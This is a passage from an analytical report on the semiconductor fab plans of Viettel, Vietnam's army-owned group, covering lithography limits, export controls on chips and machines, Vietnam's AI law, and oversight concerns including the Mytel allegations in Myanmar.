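Tata Electronics, part of India's largest conglomerate, is building a fab in Gujarat with PSMC, an established Taiwanese chipmaker. The fab will cost $11 billion, more than eight times the estimate for Hoa Lac. Even so, AsiaOne reports that Tata will begin with 55- and 90-nanometre processes and add 28 nanometres later. Viettel plans to start at 32 nanometres and has not named a partner.

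Much of the difference in cost could come from size. Tata plans to process up to 50,000 wafers a month, and at the same cost per wafer of capacity, $1.3 billion would pay for about 6,000 a month. But costs don't shrink in proportion to capacity, because even a small fab needs at least one machine for every kind of step, as well as ultra-pure water, a very steady power supply and rooms almost free of dust. VOV's *First wafer fabrication plant to take shape in Vietnam* gives $50 billion as the possible cost of a fab, which is a poor comparison because only the largest and most advanced plants cost that much.

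The $1.3 billion estimate is close to the project size at which the state subsidy reaches its legal ceiling. Officials may have set the subsidy with this plant in mind, or planned the plant's size around the subsidy.

The lack of a technology partner is a bigger problem than the budget. A chipmaker that licenses its process provides tested settings for each of the roughly 1,000 steps and sends engineers who know what goes wrong. As a rough illustration, if each step went right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would survive all 1,000, compared with about 90% if each step went right 99.99% of the time. A newcomer that had to find those settings alone could spend years producing mostly faulty chips.

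The choice of 32 nanometres may make a partner harder to find. Intel and a few others produced chips at this node from about 2010, but TSMC went directly from 40 to 28 nanometres. Viettel has since removed the reference to 32 nanometres from its website. It may have been reconsidering the node, though it has not announced a change.

### Why the type of DUV machine matters

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto the wafer. The measure of how finely it prints is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next:

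smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers can lower k1 with better techniques, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure, and production becomes very difficult below about 0.3.

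The most capable DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In a dry machine, air fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, and the aperture reaches about 0.93. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or about 52 nanometres. An immersion machine has a thin layer of water in the gap instead, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres.

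The number in a process node's name is smaller than the half-pitch the process requires. Intel's published 32-nanometre process, for example, had lines repeating every 112.5 nanometres, a half-pitch of about 56 nanometres. The table gives the k1 each type of machine would need to print the tightest metal lines of three processes in one exposure.

| Process | Half-pitch | k1 on a dry machine | k1 on an immersion machine |
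|---|---|---|---|
| 55 nm | About 80 nm | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 32 nm (Intel) | 56 nm | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 28 nm (TSMC) | 45 nm | 0.22 (impossible) | 0.31 |

A dry machine can thus easily handle Tata's first processes. It could in theory just manage a 32-nanometre process, but the margin is too small for a beginner, and even Intel used immersion lithography for the most demanding layers. A fab with only dry machines could split one pattern between two exposures, each with lines twice as far apart, but it would have to align the two almost perfectly, and the extra steps would add cost and errors.

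Viettel's plans for VGC v1.0 also suggest that its plant will use immersion lithography. The company told VnExpress that it chose 28 nanometres partly because its own plant could make the chip once the plant is finished. The 28-nanometre generation is a slightly smaller version of the 32-nanometre one and uses much the same equipment, so Viettel could plausibly move between the two. It would still have to adapt the chip, because designers fit each layout to one manufacturer's process.

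Under rules that the Dutch government widened in September 2024, ASML needs a licence to export its NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i and later immersion machines outside the European Union. It also needs one for its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips. Dry DUV machines do not need a licence, and some older second-hand immersion models may not either. Officials decide case by case, and Viettel's military ownership could affect their decision. Nikon is the main alternative supplier of immersion machines, but Japan has its own export controls.

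Reuters could not find out which type of machine Viettel wants. A dry machine would be easier to get, but Viettel would then probably have to start at an older node, much as Tata is doing. That might be the better plan for a first fab.

### What the fab could make

Viettel has named aerospace, telecoms, vehicles, medical devices and automation as markets for the plant. A working 32-nanometre line would suit many chips in these fields, including base-station processors, car controllers and signal processors for missiles and radars. Carmakers take years to approve a new supplier, so telecom and defence customers would probably come first. The plant would need a separate production line to make the X-band radar module, because the module uses gallium nitride on silicon carbide instead of ordinary silicon.

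Viettel's own needs would not keep even a small fab busy. If each of its 30,000 5G stations had three radio units, each with one digital front end of about 100 square millimetres, the size of the A7, the network would need 90,000 chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 600 chips of that size, so Viettel would need 150 wafers before allowing for faulty chips. That is less than a day's output for a fab that processes 6,000 wafers a month. The plant will therefore need many outside customers or a continuing subsidy. The government also wants it to train engineers and give Vietnamese designers a quicker way to test their chips. These goals are easier to achieve at low volume, but they are unlikely to pay for the plant.

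Viettel's planned process could not produce leading AI processors. NVIDIA's H200 has 80 billion transistors, compared with 300 million in VGC v1.0. Intel's 32-nanometre process fitted about 7.5 million transistors into a square millimetre, so an H200 made that way would cover nearly 10,700 square millimetres. A standard lithography machine can print a chip of at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure. Viettel would have to spread the design over at least 13 very large chips, which would use far more electricity for the same work, and it would still have to buy the fast memory that sits beside the processor. People's Army Newspaper argues for domestic chipmaking partly by citing military chips of 5 to 7 nanometres, which the planned process could not produce either.

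Smaller AI chips are more realistic. The Business Times reports that Viettel and FPT announced plans in January 2026 to develop AI chips together for cameras, drones and other devices. A camera that only recognises people or number plates can use a small, already trained model, which a 28- or 32-nanometre chip can run.

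## What does military ownership mean for national AI and computing?

Military ownership gives Vietnam a builder that follows government orders and can wait years for a return. It also leaves outsiders with few ways to check what Viettel does with data and public money. It could complicate purchases of American chips too, though Viettel has already obtained about a thousand advanced GPUs.

### The case for an army-owned builder

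Viettel's supporters argue that it can take on projects that private firms have good reason to avoid. A fab loses money for years before it sells reliable chips, and private shareholders may not wait that long. Viettel's only owner is the state, which wants the fab for reasons other than profit.

The armed forces are also a dependable customer. Viettel already sells them missiles and radars, so its engineers can design a radar module knowing that they will probably buy it. But armies order too few chips to fill a fab's capacity on their own.

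Supporters also want sensitive data and chips to stay in state hands. Viettel could design an encryption chip with the state's cryptography agency, and a ministry using Viettel's language models would not have to send its documents abroad. But state control does not require military ownership, since VNPT, the rival telecom group, is owned by the state and not by the army. The case for military ownership is therefore strong for radar and encryption chips, but much weaker for software that drafts letters for civil servants.

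### Who checks Viettel?

Viettel answers first to the defence ministry, which supervises it, buys from it and gives it some of its assignments. The State Audit Office, which reports to the National Assembly, can examine how state companies use public money, but it omits state secrets from its published findings.

Viettel publishes yearly totals for revenue, profit and assets. These can show that the group is healthy, but not what the fab has cost so far or what a ministry pays for an AI assistant. A few subsidiaries, including the one that holds the foreign networks, have publicly traded shares and must disclose more, but Viettel AI and Viettel Semi are centres within the group and have no outside shareholders.

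The Party and the ministry may watch Viettel more closely than shareholders would, as its defenders can argue, but the public sees little of their findings.

### How the AI law treats civilian and military work

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and applies to much of what Viettel does. It exempts AI activities "dedicated solely" to defence, security and cipher purposes (government English translation, VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the exemption covers activities rather than companies, army ownership alone does not take Viettel outside the law.

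The law has no clause on systems that serve both civilians and soldiers, but the word "solely" in its military exemption, read literally, means that it covers them. It would apply to an assistant for civil servants but not to targeting software for a drone. If Viettel trained one language model for both ministries and army units, the law should cover the training, because part of its purpose is civilian. A separate army copy, tuned on military files and running on a military network, would probably be exempt. The law does not specify who decides in doubtful cases, and the defence ministry would be well placed to decide for its own projects.

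For a system the law covers, Viettel is the provider and the court or ministry using it is the deployer. The provider rates its own system as low, medium or high risk before release, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology of any rating above low. A high-risk system must then pass an assessment of matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Prime Minister sets the official list of high-risk systems that need an outside assessor, and providers may assess the others themselves.

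An AI assistant for judges looks high-risk under the law's definition, since a wrong answer could damage someone's legal rights. But Viettel makes the first classification itself. Officials can suspend a system or order Viettel to reclassify it if they find the company's declaration was dishonest. It is hard to know whether science ministry officials would do that to a company led by a general.

Secrecy can also limit oversight of civilian systems. An agency that operates a high-risk system must publish an impact assessment, but without state secrets, business secrets or personal data. Inspectors can demand logs and training data, subject to the law on state secrets. Providers must explain their systems but need not disclose source code or model parameters. A citizen could therefore learn that a ministry uses a Viettel assistant and what risks the ministry sees, but be unable to verify this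 information.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to the older assistants. Systems operating before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Viettel's newer legal model does not qualify for the delay if it entered service after the law took effect.

### Phone records and court files

Viettel carries the private communications of millions of people. The Cybersecurity Law that took effect in 2019 required telecom and internet companies, including private ones, to give user information to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, on written request. Because Viettel is part of the army, its records are already inside the security forces, whereas a private operator's records stay outside until someone requests them.

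The army also has a role in political control online. In 2017 a general announced that a military unit called Force 47 had more than 10,000 people countering what the Party considers wrong views on the internet. Reporters Without Borders ranked Vietnam 173rd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, so domestic journalists are unlikely to investigate how an army company handles data. None of this shows that Viettel has misused its Vietnamese customers' records, but an outsider would need to see its access logs to find out.

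The judges' assistant also raises a concern about judicial independence. Vietnam's constitution requires judges to decide cases independently, although it treats state power as unified and divides the work among the legislature, the government and the courts rather than separating powers in the American sense. A judge's questions to the assistant can reveal which way a case is heading, and the passages it retrieves can influence the result. The conflict of interest is clearest when the army, a ministry or Viettel itself is a party to the case.

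The AI law leaves decisions, and responsibility for them, with people, but it does not keep the questions a judge asks the assistant private. The courts could keep them private by running the assistant on their own servers and holding the logs themselves. A copy of Viettel's 120-billion-parameter model fits on two H200 GPUs, so a national court system could probably afford this. Viettel would still supply and update the software, but it would not need to see the cases.

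### Mytel in Myanmar

The most detailed allegations against Viettel concern Mytel, a mobile operator in Myanmar that launched in 2018. Viettel owns 49% of it, and Myanmar's army holds a stake through one of its companies.

In December 2020, the activist group Justice For Myanmar alleged in a long investigation, *Nodes of Corruption, Lines of Abuse*, that Viettel officials maintained secret military infrastructure, transferred military and dual-use technology, and worked on bases closed to the civilian government of the time. According to the group, a Viettel subsidiary led the construction of at least 38 Mytel towers on army bases, mostly in areas where ethnic minorities live. The group thought the towers might support military communications.

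Some of the evidence came from Viettel Construction Myanmar, which had accidentally put internal files online, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar investigations find companies complicit in human rights violations*. Such files are good evidence of where the company built towers. It is harder to establish what the towers carried, because soldiers on a base also make ordinary phone calls.

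The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited 21 companies named in the investigation to reply, and five did, including Nokia and NEC. After the February 2021 coup in Myanmar, it asked Viettel about Justice For Myanmar's call for businesses to cut ties with state entities. Viettel did not answer, according to the centre's *Viettel did not respond*.

In June 2022, Justice For Myanmar alleged that Mytel was helping the junta track deserters. According to *Justice for Myanmar*, a report by the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia (RFA), the group described data that included soldiers' names and ranks and the call records of most military personnel. The group's spokesperson, Yadanar Maung, warned that Viettel and Vietnam's defence ministry could also misuse the data, though this was a warning about possible misuse, not a documented case. Viettel did not immediately respond to RFA's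 request for comment.

Separately, Li reports in *We are calling for the Myanmar public to boycott Mytel* that Facebook closed 13 fake accounts and 10 pages linked to Mytel, Viettel and a Vietnamese public relations firm in February 2020. Facebook could examine internal data on the accounts, so its finding is stronger than an activist group's suspicion. However, the finding concerns covert online publicity, not access to phone records.

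The Mytel case is relevant to Vietnam because Viettel staff are alleged to have done military work through a civilian phone company. However, conditions in Myanmar differ greatly from those in Vietnam, and Viettel shares control of Mytel with local partners.

### Private rivals and the police ministry's data centre

Analysts also ask how Viettel's assignments affect private firms. Design & Reuse's *Can Vietnam's SOEs Manufacture a Semiconductor Industry?*, which introduces an article by Matthew Barsing, says the test is whether state companies can carry out industrial policy without crowding out the private sector. Barsing was writing about an order the prime minister gave Viettel in April 2024.

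Assigning a project to Viettel can put rivals at a disadvantage even if they never lose a contract. The 2023 language model project gave Viettel a head start with official text and government users. The chip subsidy covers only the country's first small fab, so a second builder would compete with a subsidised plant. Viettel also hires from the same small pool of chip and AI engineers as its rivals.

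So far there is little sign that Viettel has displaced FPT. FPT's GPU cluster ranks above Viettel's H200 cluster, FPT has its own chip testing plant, and the two companies plan to develop AI chips together. CMC, a smaller company, may have more to lose because it has less money to build computing capacity before customers arrive.

The effect of Viettel's military ownership depends largely on how officials apply the AI law. The law provides for fair and transparent access to computing and data, along with vouchers to help startups pay for computing, shared data and Vietnamese language models. It also requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on "national artificial intelligence infrastructure", which can include company-owned data centres. The Prime Minister is to list those applications. If Viettel comes to own most of the approved data centres, its competitors may have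 to rent from it.

The Ministry of Public Security, not Viettel, runs the National Data Center, which holds the main store of official data. The ministry inaugurated the centre at Hoa Lac in August 2025. The law places a National Database for Artificial Intelligence there and requires ministries to connect their own databases to it. The Ministry of Public Security also took over MobiFone, one of Viettel's main mobile competitors, earlier in 2025.

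Viettel may need the police ministry's cooperation to train future models on official data. This arrangement keeps the army from holding all of that data, but it gives citizens only limited protection from surveillance because the army and the police both answer to the Party.

### American chips for a military company

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places countries in groups that help determine which exports need a licence. Vietnam is in group D:1, for national security concerns, and D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). D:1 is the group that matters for GPUs. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporting NVIDIA's H200 to a D:1 country requires a licence unless the country also belongs to certain more trusted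 groups. Vietnam is in none of those groups, so H200 exports there need a licence.

BIS measures chips partly by "total processing performance", which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

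Viettel and FPT each have about a thousand leading AI processors, so the US-ASEAN Business Council overstates these controls when it says they prevent access to such chips. NVIDIA works openly with Viettel, so BIS most likely licensed the sales. It is much harder to check whether BIS has ever refused a licence, because US law generally keeps applications confidential.

Viettel's military ownership does not seem to trigger a separate US licence requirement. In 2025, the US rules on military end users applied to a short list of countries that included China and Myanmar but not Vietnam. Licensing officers can still consider who owns a buyer. Viettel would also have to be careful about passing controlled American technology to Mytel, in which Myanmar's army is a partner.

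On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced the newest restrictions, a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Vietnam is not on that list, but it already needed licences because it is in D:1.

Another part of the rule affects Viettel's cloud business more directly. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that this group consists of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China and Myanmar. Viettel rents out H200 computing, so it and its suppliers will have to check who the customers are and who owns them. A data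 centre that was already selling significant computing power to such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

Vietnam has been trying to leave D:1 and D:3. In February 2026, President Donald Trump told To Lam that he would instruct US agencies to remove Vietnam from the control list, according to The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026). Sujai Shivakumar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought this would allow access to high-end American chipmaking tools and software, DTiNews reports. Trump's promise did not itself change the regulations, and Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Van Thang was still asking for the removal in late August, according to VietNamNet's *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam* (2026).

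Leaving D:1 would remove the current reason Vietnam needs a licence for each H200, but the requirement could return because the November rule lets the US commerce secretary add countries to the list of five. An army-owned buyer that rents out computing power would be an obvious subject for questions in any such review.
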